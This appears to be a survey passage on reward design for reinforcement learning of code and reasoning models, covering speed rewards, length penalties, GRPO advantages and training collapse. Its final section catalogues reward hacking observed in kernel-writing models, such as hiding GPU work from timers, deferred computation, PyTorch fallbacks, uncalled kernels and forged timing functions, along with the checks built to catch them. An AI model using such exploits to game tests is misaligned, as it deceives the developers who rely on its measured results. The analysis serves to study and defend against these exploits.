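The best threshold reward in the table gives a correct program outside the top 30% the same reward as a wrong one. Still, $p_{100}$ stayed within a point of its value for correctness training on the same tests. Adding the rewards for correctness and speed together did more harm, because a fast wrong program could then earn part of the reward, and the share of correct programs fell to 35.8%. On CWM, a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, the same change lowered correctness only from 70.2% to 68.3%, perhaps because that model depended less on wrong programs for reward.

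Ranks were not essential to these gains. A fixed limit of 0.5 seconds per test, which requires no human solutions during training, gave a $p_{50}$ 1.9 points below that of the best ranked reward. The difference would have been clear at 2 points.

Chambon and colleagues also tested their reward formulas before training any model with them. They passed human solutions of increasing quality through each formula and recorded how the simulated pass rate changed. Across the Qwen models they later trained, $p_{30}$ correlated strongly with how steadily the simulated pass rate rose with quality (0.79), but not with how noisy the curve was (0.00). They had already removed the noisiest candidates, so the lack of correlation does not show that noise is harmless. The strong correlation supports a practical form of monotonicity, in which the reward rises with quality after timing, filtering and rounding,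 and not just in the formula.

### Measuring progress towards an expert's time

Jing and colleagues set the scale of each task with two programs, a slow baseline and a fast version written by an expert. If these take $T_b$ and $T_r$, a correct candidate that takes $T_c$ earns

$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{T_b - T_c}{T_b - T_r},\ 0,\ 1\right),$$

which is the share of the gap it closes. It also earns 0.16 for beating the baseline and 0.10 for matching the expert. With a baseline of 10 seconds and an expert time of 2, a program that takes 6 seconds earns 0.66, and any program that takes 2 seconds or less earns the maximum of 1.26. The values would be the same if all the times were in milliseconds.

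This handles differences in scale well, but it magnifies noise on tasks where the expert is only slightly faster than the baseline. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the expert takes 9, a timing error of 0.2 milliseconds changes the reward by 0.2. Jing and colleagues timed each program only once during training.

Failed programs earn between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on whether they contain code, compile, run, and produce an output. A correct program always earns at least 0.15. The differences between the rewards for failed programs are small, but GRPO enlarges them when all the programs in a group fail, as it did with the prediction reward in Wang's experiments. Here the enlarged differences steer the model towards working code. When Baronio and colleagues had tried rewarding kernels for compiling or running, their model produced kernels that compiled but were wrong.

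The next table shows results for Qwen3-32B on 306 test tasks in six programming languages.

| Training reward | Correct | Faster than baseline | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 11.1% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| Full reward | 54.6% | 46.4% | 38.6% |
| Full, without the bonus for beating the baseline | 40.5% | 32.0% | 25.4% |
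| Full, without the bonus for matching the expert | 39.9% | 31.1% | 25.1% |
| Full, without steps for failed programs | 39.5% | 31.1% | 24.2% |

The model trained on running time and the model trained on correctness each beat the baseline on 97 tasks. The running-time model wrote fewer correct programs, but 84% of them were faster than the baseline, compared with 63% for the correctness model. The model trained on the full reward had a high pass rate, and its correct programs were faster than the baseline about as often as the running-time model's.

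The ablations give a reason for caution about the full reward's large advantage over running time alone in the last two columns. The share of correct programs fell by 15 percentage points when the bonus for matching the expert was removed. This is hard to explain, because the bonus is only 0.10 and only programs that are already correct and very fast can earn it. Jing and colleagues trained every version with the same single seed and selected each model's checkpoint at its highest smoothed training reward, so differences of this size might reflect chance or the selection of checkpoints. They accept that the results do not prove any one part of the reward necessary.

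### Final quality and stability

These studies give good reason to avoid rewarding the raw speedup ratio when the goal is faster programs, but little reason to believe that it makes training collapse. Dai and colleagues obtained much better kernels with milestones, but they report no collapse for the model trained on raw speedup, even though they used PPO, the method that large rewards should disturb most. The test may have been mild because that model's geometric mean speedup over torch.compile was 1.25, so most of its rewards were probably small, and because a separate pool of 128 GPUs kept other work from disturbing the timings.

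Training collapsed when Dai and colleagues left out either the fine-tuning on successful attempts or the pretraining of the critic. Both runs used the bounded milestone reward. Without fine-tuning, the policy became much more random as its reward fell. Without pretraining, the critic never learned to predict returns and the agent's attempts became extremely long. An early training run had also collapsed after 17 steps. They traced this to CUDA code being so rare in the model's original training data that the model assigned tiny probabilities to some necessary tokens. Small rounding differences between the training and sampling software then made PPO's probability ratios fluctuate wildly, which no change to the reward formula would have prevented.

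Kevin's training became unstable with an unbounded reward. At around step 48, the model began its reasoning with odd phrases such as "Okay Amigos", and about 15 steps later it started to produce repetitive nonsense. A KL penalty slowed learning without preventing this. Baronio and colleagues delayed the nonsense until step 100 by clipping the gradient's norm to 0.05 and dividing each output's loss by a constant instead of by its length. This does not show that outlying rewards caused the instability, because they introduced both changes together and clipping limits large gradients whatever their cause. GRPO had also already limited each advantage to about 7.9 in their groups of 64 samples, however large the speedup. Baronio and colleagues did not try a capped reward, so the cause remains unknown.

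The most complete failure came from a bounded reward. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded speed alone, without requiring correctness, the share of correct programs fell to zero with both of their methods for judging speed. In Jing and colleagues' study, none of the models collapsed for long, including the one trained on running time alone. They do not give the formula for that reward, so it is unclear whether it was bounded. The full reward, which was bounded, peaked and then declined late in training.

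Li et al. and Mahmud et al. both clipped their rewards to limit the influence of extreme speedups. Neither team trained a model without the clip, so they did not test whether clipping makes training on execution speed more stable.

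## Experiments that add or multiply a length term

A program can count the tokens in an answer exactly, so experiments on answer length avoid the noise that complicates rewards for speed. Shorter answers take less compute to generate, and reasoning models often write far more than a problem requires. Many designers therefore add a length term to the correctness reward or multiply the two.

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about boundedness, because every training run limits output length, so even a penalty proportional to length is bounded. Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions*, came closer to testing a bound by rewarding length alone. They trained one-billion-parameter models to write summaries of a requested length. One reward fell by 1 for each word outside the permitted range. Another fell exponentially and stayed between 0 and 1.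 Within the range, it was sometimes also higher for lengths near the target. On Llama-3.2-1B, the linear penalty raised the share of summaries that met the request from 34.1% to 70.5%, and the bounded reward raised it to 61.2%. On Gemma-3-1B, the bounded reward did better on every measure.

### L1's sum and product

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for a number of tokens stated in the prompt. Their first reward is a sum:

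$$r = c - \alpha\,|n^* - n|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n^*$ is the requested length and $n$ is the actual length. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. A correct answer scores below a wrong answer of the requested length only if it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens. Since the targets ranged from 100 to 4,000 tokens and outputs stopped at about 4,000, this could happen only in extreme cases.

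Their second reward treats the requested length as a maximum and multiplies:

$$r = c \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n^* - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

With the same $\alpha$, a correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, and one 1,667 tokens shorter earns the full 1. A correct answer 1,667 tokens over the limit earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so this correctness gate does not keep every correct answer above every wrong one. The reward also saturates, so with a limit of 4,000 tokens, every correct answer shorter than 2,333 tokens earns 1, and shortening it further does not increase the reward.

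The model trained on the product was as accurate as one trained without length control, while the model trained on the sum was about 1% less accurate. When asked for short answers, the product model averaged 46.2% on four mathematics benchmarks with 720 tokens, and the sum model averaged 41.2% with 758. These results do not show that multiplying is better, because Aggarwal and Welleck made the product model by training the finished sum model for another 120 steps. The two rewards also set different goals. The sum trains the model to hit an exact length, so it spends as many tokens on an easy problem as on a hard one.

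*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both rewards in the same order, with about 300 steps on the sum and 100 on the product. Its largest length budget was 16,384 tokens. With L1's $\alpha$, a 1,000-token answer to a prompt with that budget would lose 4.6, far more than a correct answer earns, so larger budgets require a smaller $\alpha$.

### How length enters the advantage

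Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, worked out what GRPO does with each kind of reward. Let $R$ be the task reward and $S$ a length score that is higher for shorter outputs, both between 0 and 1. Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which leaves

$$\text{sum } R + \lambda S: \quad (R - \mu_R) + \lambda(S - \mu_S)$$

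$$\text{product } RS: \quad R(S - \mu_S) + \mu_S(R - \mu_R) - \sigma_{RS}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the group's means and $\sigma_{RS}$ is the covariance of $R$ and $S$. In the sum, the length score has the same weight $\lambda$ for good and bad outputs, so the policy can make up for lost quality by writing less. In the product, its weight is $R$, so a wrong output gains nothing from being short.

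The table shows the advantages in a group of four outputs. Short outputs are half the average length, and long outputs are 1.5 times the average. The length score is 0.86 for short outputs and 0.67 for long ones, and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Output | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| Correct, long | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Wrong, short | −0.80 | −0.99 |
| Wrong, long | −1.17 | −0.99 |

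If all four outputs are wrong, the product gives each an advantage of 0, while the sum gives the short ones 1 and the long ones −1, however small $\lambda$ is. This happens through the same cancellation that made Wang's agents repeat themselves.

If all four are correct, the sum and the product give identical advantages, and length alone determines the update. Li and colleagues prove that some of the best outputs in such a group get negative advantages, however weak the length term is. They therefore discard groups in which every output earns the maximum task reward.

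They also show that, when correctness is 0 or 1, a product is equal to a gated sum:

$$RS = R + R\,(S - 1)$$

The right-hand side is the correctness reward plus a length penalty that applies only to correct outputs. On pass-or-fail tasks, the important decision is therefore whether length should affect the reward of wrong outputs, and writing the formula with a plus or a multiplication sign makes no difference in itself.

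### Group Relative Reward Rescaling

Li and colleagues call their own method Group Relative Reward Rescaling. It multiplies the task reward by

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\ell$ is the output's length and $\bar{\ell}$ the group's average. With their $\alpha$ of 0.33 for mathematics, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75, and one twice as long earns 0.60. The factor never reaches zero, so correct answers always earn more than wrong ones. To choose $\alpha$, they ran a short trial and took the largest value for which a top-scoring output of average length almost never received a negative advantage.

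The next table gives accuracy and average tokens for models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. AIME has 30 hard competition problems each year, and MATH-500 has 500 easier ones. LC-R1 is a model that other researchers trained to reason briefly.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.4% (13,213) | 39.4% (14,032) | 92.1% (3,994) |
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.1% (11,079) | 44.7% (12,540) | 92.1% (5,006) |
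| LC-R1 | 47.9% (7,548) | 36.3% (7,960) | 89.1% (1,546) |
| GRPO, rescaled reward | 60.1% (7,923) | 46.9% (8,582) | 94.0% (1,764) |

Rescaling shortened the answers with little or no loss of accuracy. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, it cut average length from 10,956 to 7,504 tokens, while the score fell from 42.4 to 41.6. LC-R1 did much worse on AIME. Its reward is also a product, by the identity above, because it gives a brevity bonus only to correct outputs. The gap must therefore come from the shape of the length term or from other differences in training.

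The shape of the length penalty can strongly affect accuracy. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues tested another penalty that applies only to correct outputs but measures length in standard deviations of the group's lengths. At its stronger setting, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO and 88.7% for their method. They explain that on easy problems the lengths are nearly equal, so a few extra tokens incur a large penalty and the model learns to skip necessary steps. When every output is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards would magnify those small differences under either formula. Discarding such groups may therefore also explain part of the gap.

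Li and colleagues found that with a plain sum, outputs shortened rapidly and the task reward fell for every $\lambda$ they tried, while results with the product kept improving. Training also collapsed with the sum used for the model Kimi k1.5, which adds $\lambda$ times a length score. The score runs from 0.5 for the shortest output in the group to −0.5 for the longest, but is never positive for a wrong output. For any $\lambda$ below 2, the reward is bounded and every correct output earns more than every wrong one. Li and colleagues blame the lack of a gate, which lets length change the rewards of wrong outputs. If they are right, neither the bound nor the correct ranking was enough to prevent the collapse.

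### Where a product and a gated sum differ

The identity no longer holds when rewards are graded. Li and colleagues tested this case on chat with a learned reward model, so their results are only indirect evidence about verifiable rewards. They passed each score through the sigmoid that Fu and colleagues proposed, which kept $R$ between 0 and 1.

Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto from 77.2 to 90.6, but doubled the average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rescaling, the score reached 92.8 and answers averaged 1,178 tokens. On AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 40.1 to 33.9, while rescaling raised it to 44.1.

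A gated sum needs a threshold here, above which the full length penalty applies. This breaks monotonicity, because an output just above the threshold earns less than an equally long output just below it. At every threshold Li and colleagues tried, the final task reward was lower than with ordinary GRPO, and the answers became shorter than the starting model's. They attribute this to the sudden drop in reward at the threshold.

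The jump was probably tiny, though. They list an $\alpha$ of 0.00133 for chat, which would make the penalty on an answer of average length only about 0.0013. Such a small difference could matter only if GRPO enlarged it, as it does when the sigmoid has brought all the rewards in a group close to 1. The same effect could explain why answers first grew longer and then shorter during training with the product, since length begins to matter once the quality scores are nearly tied.

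### Which length rewards collapse

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, compared 11 reward configurations on the same model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO and groups of 16. Their main comparison used

$$r = c + 0.3\,c f - \beta\,(1-c) f, \qquad f = 1 - \ell/L$$

where $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $L$ is the limit of 8,192. Correct outputs earn a bonus for brevity, and $\beta$ sets how much length affects wrong ones. The table shows results on MATH-500 after 1,200 steps, except for the correctness-only run, which is at step 1,000. In the last formula before ACOER, $n$ is the total number of output tokens.

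| Reward | Length affects | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only | no outputs | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| $\beta = 0$, first run | correct | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| $\beta = 0$, second run | correct | 59.6% | 591 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | all | 65.8% | 901 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | all | 61.8% | 991 |
| $\beta = 0.10$ | all | 66.2% | 1,453 |
| $c - 0.3\,\ell/L$ | all | 68.0% | 561 |
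| $e^{-\ell/L}$ if correct, −1 if wrong | correct | 55.8% | 1,005 |
| $1/n$ if correct, $-1/n$ if wrong | all | 65.6% | 943 |
| ACOER (adaptive) | correct | 88.4% | 2,134 |

Every fixed formula in the table is bounded and ranks all correct outputs above all wrong ones, so the collapses have to do with how these rewards use length. The formula with $1/n$, for example, meets both conditions but can reward shortening an answer more than correcting it. A correct answer earns 0.002 at 500 tokens and 0.0002 at 5,000, while a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens earns −0.0002. Shortening the correct answer from 5,000 tokens to 500 therefore raises the reward 4.5 times as much as correcting the wrong one at the same length.

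Lee and colleagues identify two routes to collapse. The first starts with a length penalty on wrong outputs. In groups with both correct and wrong outputs, the penalty pushes steadily towards shorter reasoning. In groups where every output is wrong, only the penalty makes the rewards differ, and GRPO enlarges that difference. Their argument supports the conclusion that the advantage stays large however small the penalty becomes. Their claim that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths converge is wrong, because it cannot exceed 3.87 in a group of 16 and is always 1 in the groups of two that their proof considers.

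The second route needs no penalty on wrong outputs. When every output in a group is correct, the brevity bonus determines the whole update, and the model may shorten its reasoning until it starts to fail. If each output has a 90% chance of being correct, 19% of groups of 16 will be entirely correct. Even if that chance is only 20%, just 2.8% of groups will have no correct output. The second route is therefore likely to do more harm on problems that the model usually solves.

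Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising wrong outputs for length is the main cause of collapse, but their experiments support this less clearly than they suggest. As written, the $\beta$ term penalises the shortest wrong outputs most, so it encourages longer ones, which is the opposite of what their theory assumes. Collapse began at step 600 with $\beta = 0.01$, at 800 with 0.05 and at 1,000 with 0.10, as would be expected if the term resists shortening. All five runs in this comparison also gave correct outputs the same brevity bonus, and that bonus may have caused the collapse. The only run that survived was one of the two with $\beta = 0$, which would happen 40% of the time if survival were random.

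The exponential reward also counts against their conclusion. They group it with the rewards that penalise wrong outputs for length, but it gives every wrong output −1. Training with it collapsed even though length affected only the reward for correct outputs.

The paper's own method, ACOER, rewards brevity only in correct outputs. It compares each output's length with a running average for correct outputs instead of a fixed limit. During training, the weight on brevity starts at 0.02, rises by 2% while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% when accuracy drops by more than two points. The trained model used 62% fewer tokens than the starting model with almost the same accuracy on MATH-500, although accuracy on level 5, the hardest, fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

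ACOER avoided collapse in the reported run, but so did one of the two runs with a fixed bonus. The published formula also doesn't fully define a bounded reward. It takes the logarithm of a number that becomes negative when a correct answer is more than about 2% longer than the running average, so the training code must limit that number in some way.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a different remedy, GRPO-λ, which applies the length penalty only to the prompts with the highest share of correct outputs, so the model learns to solve a problem before it learns to solve it briefly. This protects difficult problems but concentrates the penalty on the groups where the second route operates.

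### Keeping the factors above zero

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, trained Qwen3-8B to reason more efficiently, using a product whose penalty factors always stay above zero. A wrong answer earns 0. For a correct one, another language model labels each of the $N$ steps as useful, mechanical, redundant, an unnecessary reversal or an error, and the reward is

$$Q = S_u \cdot \prod_k (1 - \lambda_k r_k) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + 0.5\ln(N+1)}$$

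Here $S_u$ is the share of useful steps and $r_k$ is the share with undesirable label $k$. The weights $\lambda_k$ run from 0.05 for mechanical steps to 0.40 for errors. Since they are all below 1, no undesirable label can reduce the reward to zero. A correct solution with six useful steps, three redundant steps and one wrong step earns 0.25. A solution with 30 steps in the same proportions earns 0.20, so the length factor makes only a modest difference. A correct solution with no useful steps earns 0, because nothing keeps $S_u$ above zero.

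Liu and colleagues rejected a plain sum because brevity could cancel out quality. Their full method averaged 66.4% on four science and mathematics benchmarks with 5,815 tokens. Without the length factor, the average was 63.3% with 7,882 tokens. Replacing the whole product with a penalty for overlong outputs gave 59.8% with 6,424 tokens. These comparisons support including a length factor in this product, but they do not show that multiplying the terms was necessary, because Liu and colleagues did not train a version that added the same terms.

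### What a sum can still teach

Liu and colleagues point out that their reward stays between 0 and 1 but gives no signal when every output is wrong, so they used a sum in an earlier stage of training. On problems the model solved less than half the time, they supplied a chain of easier questions leading to the answer. Half the reward came from the share of those questions answered correctly before the first mistake. A model that answered only the first two of four questions correctly received 0.25 even if it never reached the final answer. This stage accounted for most of the method's gain in accuracy. Average accuracy was 65.9% with it, compared with 55.8% for GRPO on final answers alone.

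L1's sum still provides a learning signal when every answer is wrong, because the policy can learn to match the requested length. Its product provides no signal in that case, which may be why both L1 and HyperCLOVA X THINK began with the sum. The sum is less likely than an ordinary length penalty to shrink outputs towards zero length, because it penalises answers that are too short as well as too long. It is also simple to tune, because a single weight sets how many tokens of length error offset a correct answer.

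*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) subtracts a separate length penalty from the reward for wrong answers, to stop a small model from wasting tokens on problems it cannot solve. This makes sense if the model will never be able to solve them, but if longer reasoning would eventually work, the penalty discourages the attempts the model needs to make.

### Combining a sum with a length gate

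*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) uses both addition and multiplication in the reward for a model that transcribes document pages. The reward is a weighted sum of 34 terms, each between 0 and 1 before weighting, and a length gate multiplies the seven terms that score content. The gate reduces these seven terms to zero when an output is about four times too long. For very short outputs, it leaves 30% of their value, before any deduction for repetition.

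Rangapur and colleagues multiply the content score by a gate instead of subtracting a penalty for short outputs, because subtraction could give an empty output a higher reward than half a page. This can happen if the penalty is zero when there is no text to compare. An empty output then earns 0, while half a page with a content score of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.5 earns −0.2. With the gate, half of a 5,000-character page keeps 91% of its content score, so a score of 0.3 earns about 0.27 and ranks above the empty output.

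They tested their reward terms on constructed answers before training and found another way that empty outputs could receive reward. Some terms returned a middle score when there was nothing to compare, so an empty answer received a quarter of the total. They changed these terms to return zero.

Bounding every term did not keep the sum balanced during training. Under GRPO, a term's influence depends on its weight and on how much it varies within a group. In one run, the formatting term came to influence the ranking most within ten steps, the table term's influence halved, and table scores fell. Normalising each term separately caused a different failure, because it gave penalties as much influence as the terms they were meant to protect. The policy removed formatting marks, which avoided the formatting penalty, but the formatting and overall scores both fell.

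## Reports of models exploiting timers and tests during training

A timer or a set of tests can have flaws that a model learns to exploit, whereas a program that counts tokens is unlikely to get the count wrong. Several teams that trained models to write GPU kernels have reported such exploits. Most of their accounts are case reports that describe an exploit and its repair but include no second training run without the repair. We can tell from them that an exploit can arise, but not how often or which part of the reward caused it. We can still work out what a cap on the reward would have changed in each case.

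### Work outside the timed stream

A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, but KernelBench's timer recorded a program's start and end only on the main stream. Li and colleagues found that CUDA-L1 had learned to move work onto extra streams, so the timer stopped before that work finished. Of 250 generated programs, 82 (32.8%) did this, producing a false overall speedup of 18x. If that figure is an average over all 250 programs, and the other 168 averaged about 3x, the 82 must have averaged about 49x.

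Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop this, so they changed the timer to wait for every stream before recording the end time. A cap at 3 would have lowered the false average to 3 or less, but the 82 programs would still have earned the maximum reward, so training would still have encouraged the model to write more of them.

The model found other exploits. Some programs returned a placeholder that did its computation only when the correctness test read the result, after the timer had stopped. Users on GitHub detected this trick, and Li and colleagues now check that the output is an ordinary array with memory allocated on the right device before stopping the timer. Other programs made the task smaller, for example by reducing the number of inputs processed together. Others stored earlier results by memory address and returned them when an address came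 up again. These stored results should fail the test, but a few fell within its tolerance.

They also added a model that inspects a program whenever the reward jumps sharply, and they give it the three most similar cases from a growing database of known exploits. Their rule of repeating extreme measurements on a second GPU catches random timing faults, but it would miss work hidden on an extra stream, because that work is hidden on both GPUs and the two measurements would agree.

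### Copies and fallbacks in Kevin

Baronio and colleagues found false solutions that did not involve the timer. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch reference program or inherited its code. It also wrapped broken kernels in code that switched to PyTorch when the kernel failed. A copy runs at about the baseline's speed, so it earned about 1.3 under Kevin's reward, which is below any cap a designer would choose.

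They explain that when a model cannot write correct kernels, the copies are probably the only outputs that earn a positive reward, and GRPO's normalisation then amplifies them. If only one output in a group earns a reward, its advantage is the same whatever the size of that reward, so a 0/1 reward would have reinforced the copy just as strongly.

Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger starting model with 32 billion parameters, but it also took a shortcut on tasks that combine several operations, rewriting only the simple ones and leaving the computationally heavy convolution to PyTorch. The team responded by giving zero reward to any program that contained PyTorch's neural-network functions or the Python keywords that the fallback and inheritance tricks needed. Such rules take little computation and always give the same result for the same program, but they also reject legitimate programs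 that use a banned keyword.

Another flaw in KernelBench was that it ran the reference program just before the model's kernel. The kernel could then receive the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it, so a kernel that computed only part of the output could pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the model's kernel first.

### Six false solutions under a bounded reward

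Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used a reward that was already bounded. A wrong kernel earned 0, and a correct one with speedup $s$ over PyTorch's compiler earned $\sigma(s - 0.8)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. They still observed six kinds of false solution. A program could:

- call the PyTorch operation directly;
- pass PyTorch's result through a kernel that only copied it;
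- use kernels that added zeros or multiplied by ones;
- run a kernel and discard its result;
- put the kernel in a branch that never ran;
- define a kernel and never call it.

These programs leave the computation to PyTorch, so they gain reliability rather than a false speedup. A program that matches the compiler's speed earns 0.55. Before training, GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel for 43.7% of the test problems. At that success rate, its correct kernels would have to earn 1.26 on average to match a PyTorch call that always works and runs at the compiler's speed, but the maximum reward is 1. If the reward had been $1 + s$, without the sigmoid, a speedup of 3.6 would have been enough. The bound therefore made the false solutions more attractive relative to a risky attempt at a fast kernel.

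Tehrani and colleagues added two checks. The first traces which functions the program refers to, starting from its entry point, and gives zero reward if no custom kernel is among them. This catches a kernel that is never called, but not one that only copies its input or sits in a branch that never runs. The second check uses GPT-5 as a judge to catch those cases, with a list of known tricks and a category for new ones. They do not report how often each trick occurred or how many legitimate kernels the judge rejected, and they do not describe a training run without the checks.

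### The AI CUDA Engineer

According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025 and said it produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. The system used existing language models to propose kernels and an evolutionary search to build on the best ones, without training a model.

Outside readers tested the kernels and found that some of the speedups were false. In a statement reproduced on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana AI wrote that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. It had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said it had made its evaluation more robust, and promised a revised paper.

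*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, the revision by Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), reports a search for faster kernels on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13x across all the tasks, but 1.49x without those that had exploitable flaws. Some false speedups were between 50x and 120x. CUDA-L1's final average of 3.12x also comes from KernelBench with no tasks excluded, so exploitable flaws may account for part of it too.

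A cap would not have prevented this error. A search of this kind only ranks kernels by speed, and a cap at 3 would have tied a false speedup of 120 with a real speedup of 3. The cap might also have delayed the discovery, because a suspicious speedup of 120 would have been reported as an unremarkable 3. A team that caps its rewards should therefore record the raw measurements and check those for plausibility.

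### A capped reward with and without a check

*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative case from that year because they also ran training without their repair. They trained Qwen3 models to write kernels in Triton, a language for programming GPUs from Python. A wrong kernel earned 0, and a correct one earned 1 plus its speedup, which they capped at 3 to limit the effect of timing errors.

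The cap mattered more here than it would in GRPO, because their training method adapts RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose fifteen correct kernels run at the baseline's speed and earn 2 each, and a sixteenth has a false speedup of 50. On a single turn, its advantage over the other fifteen is 49 without the cap and 2 with it. The cap shrinks the false reading's contribution to the update about 25-fold, but the update still reinforces that kernel.

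Some models defined a Triton kernel, never called it, and skipped the real computation in the mode used for timing. Liu and colleagues built a check that records which kernels actually run and treats a program as incorrect if none do. An 8-billion-parameter model kept improving with this check but stopped improving after about 50 steps without it, under the same reward cap and other settings. The cap was therefore not enough on its own, but the comparison does not show whether it helped, because they did not train a model with the check and without the cap.

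When a 14-billion-parameter model was trained with the check, the share of exploiting programs fell from about 20% to 3% on the second level of KernelBench. On the first level, the share was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, whose developers rewarded only correctness. The two models differ in other ways, but AutoTriton's rate shows that a model trained without a reward for speed can still produce false solutions.

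The check did not stop models from writing custom kernels that did very little of the work. One program passed because it ran a custom kernel, but that kernel only replaced a simple summation and took up 0.014% of the GPU's time. Liu and colleagues added the custom kernels' share of the running time to the reward. A difference of 1 is large on this scale, though they argue that speedup still dominates because the share cannot exceed 1. A kernel that does all the work at half the baseline's speed earns 2.5, more than the 2.2 earned by one that does almost none of the work at 1.2 times the baseline's speed. They also discarded most samples with a low share, and the two changes together substantially raised the proportion of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as the baseline.

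### Caps compared with repairs

The table compares these remedies in a GRPO group of eight programs. Five have no exploit, and their speedups range from 1.0 to 1.4. The other three use a timing exploit that produces a measured speedup of 50 when the true speedup is 1.0.

| Remedy | Highest advantage of an exploiting program | Slowest honest program | Fastest honest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | −0.78 | −0.77 |
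| Speedup capped at 3 | 1.28 | −1.00 | −0.54 |
| Repaired timer | −0.85 | −0.85 | 1.86 |
| Zero reward, all three detected | −1.27 | 0.42 | 1.10 |
| Zero reward, two of three detected | 2.64 | −0.37 | −0.34 |
| The same, with speedup capped at 3 | 2.13 | −0.14 | 0.31 |

As with a single faulty reading, the cap hardly changes how strongly GRPO reinforces the exploit. Repairing the timer removes the incentive, and the fastest legitimate program then gets the largest advantage. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes such a repair for agents that write kernels. Its speed score has no cap, but each timed call uses fresh inputs and has its output checked, which ended an exploit that reused stored results.

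Giving detected exploits zero reward works well when detection catches all of them. If one exploit escapes, it gets a larger advantage than it had when all three succeeded, because it is now rarer. Capping the reward lowers the detection rate needed to make exploits earn less on average than honest programs. Without a cap, an exploit caught with probability $d$ earns $(1-d)$ times its recorded speedup on average. If an honest program reliably earns 1.2, detection must catch more than 97.6% of exploits with a false speedup of 50, but only more than 60% if the reward is capped at 3. For speedups above 1,000, which *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports from a flaw in one evaluation program, the required detection rate without a cap is about 99.9%.

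Caps and milestones can also let small exploits earn as much reward as large ones. With the milestones in CUDA Agent, a trick that hides a tenth of the running time can earn the same top reward as one that hides all of it. The smaller trick is less likely to trigger a check that looks for sudden jumps. Besides using milestones, Dai and colleagues prevented the agent from editing the test scripts, blocked calls to PyTorch's ready-made functions, and made the timer wait for the GPU to finish. They did not test the milestones without these protections, so their results do not show how much exploitation the milestones prevented.

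### Exploits that the checks miss

The rate of detected exploits can fall because a model exploits the tests less, or because it has moved to exploits the detector misses. Liu and colleagues' figures come from the same check that shaped the training, so they cannot show which happened.

Some tests cannot expose a false solution, no matter how often they run. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) notes that KernelBench includes functions such as the mean of a softmax. A softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, so their mean depends only on the length of the list. A program that returns the right constant therefore passes with any random input of that length.

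Audits of kernel-writing agents that were not being trained give some idea of what stronger checks can find. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, found in 259 of them, was computing with lower numerical precision than the task required. This usually gives a real but modest speedup, which a cap would not affect. Another 134 replaced the timing functions with versions that reported false times, and 100 hid work on extra streams, as CUDA-L1's programs had.

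Language models that act as judges often disagree about kernels that have passed the tests. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports an audit of 453 fast kernels that had already passed stricter tests. The two judges both flagged only six of them, four of which were genuine exploits. One judge flagged another 34, mostly for debatable differences in how they handled unusual inputs. The other flagged eight more, which contained algebra errors that the tests had missed but were not deliberate exploits. In training, giving zero reward to every kernel the first judge flagged would have penalised many that were not exploiting anything, while giving zero reward only to kernels both judges flagged would have rewarded the eight incorrect ones.
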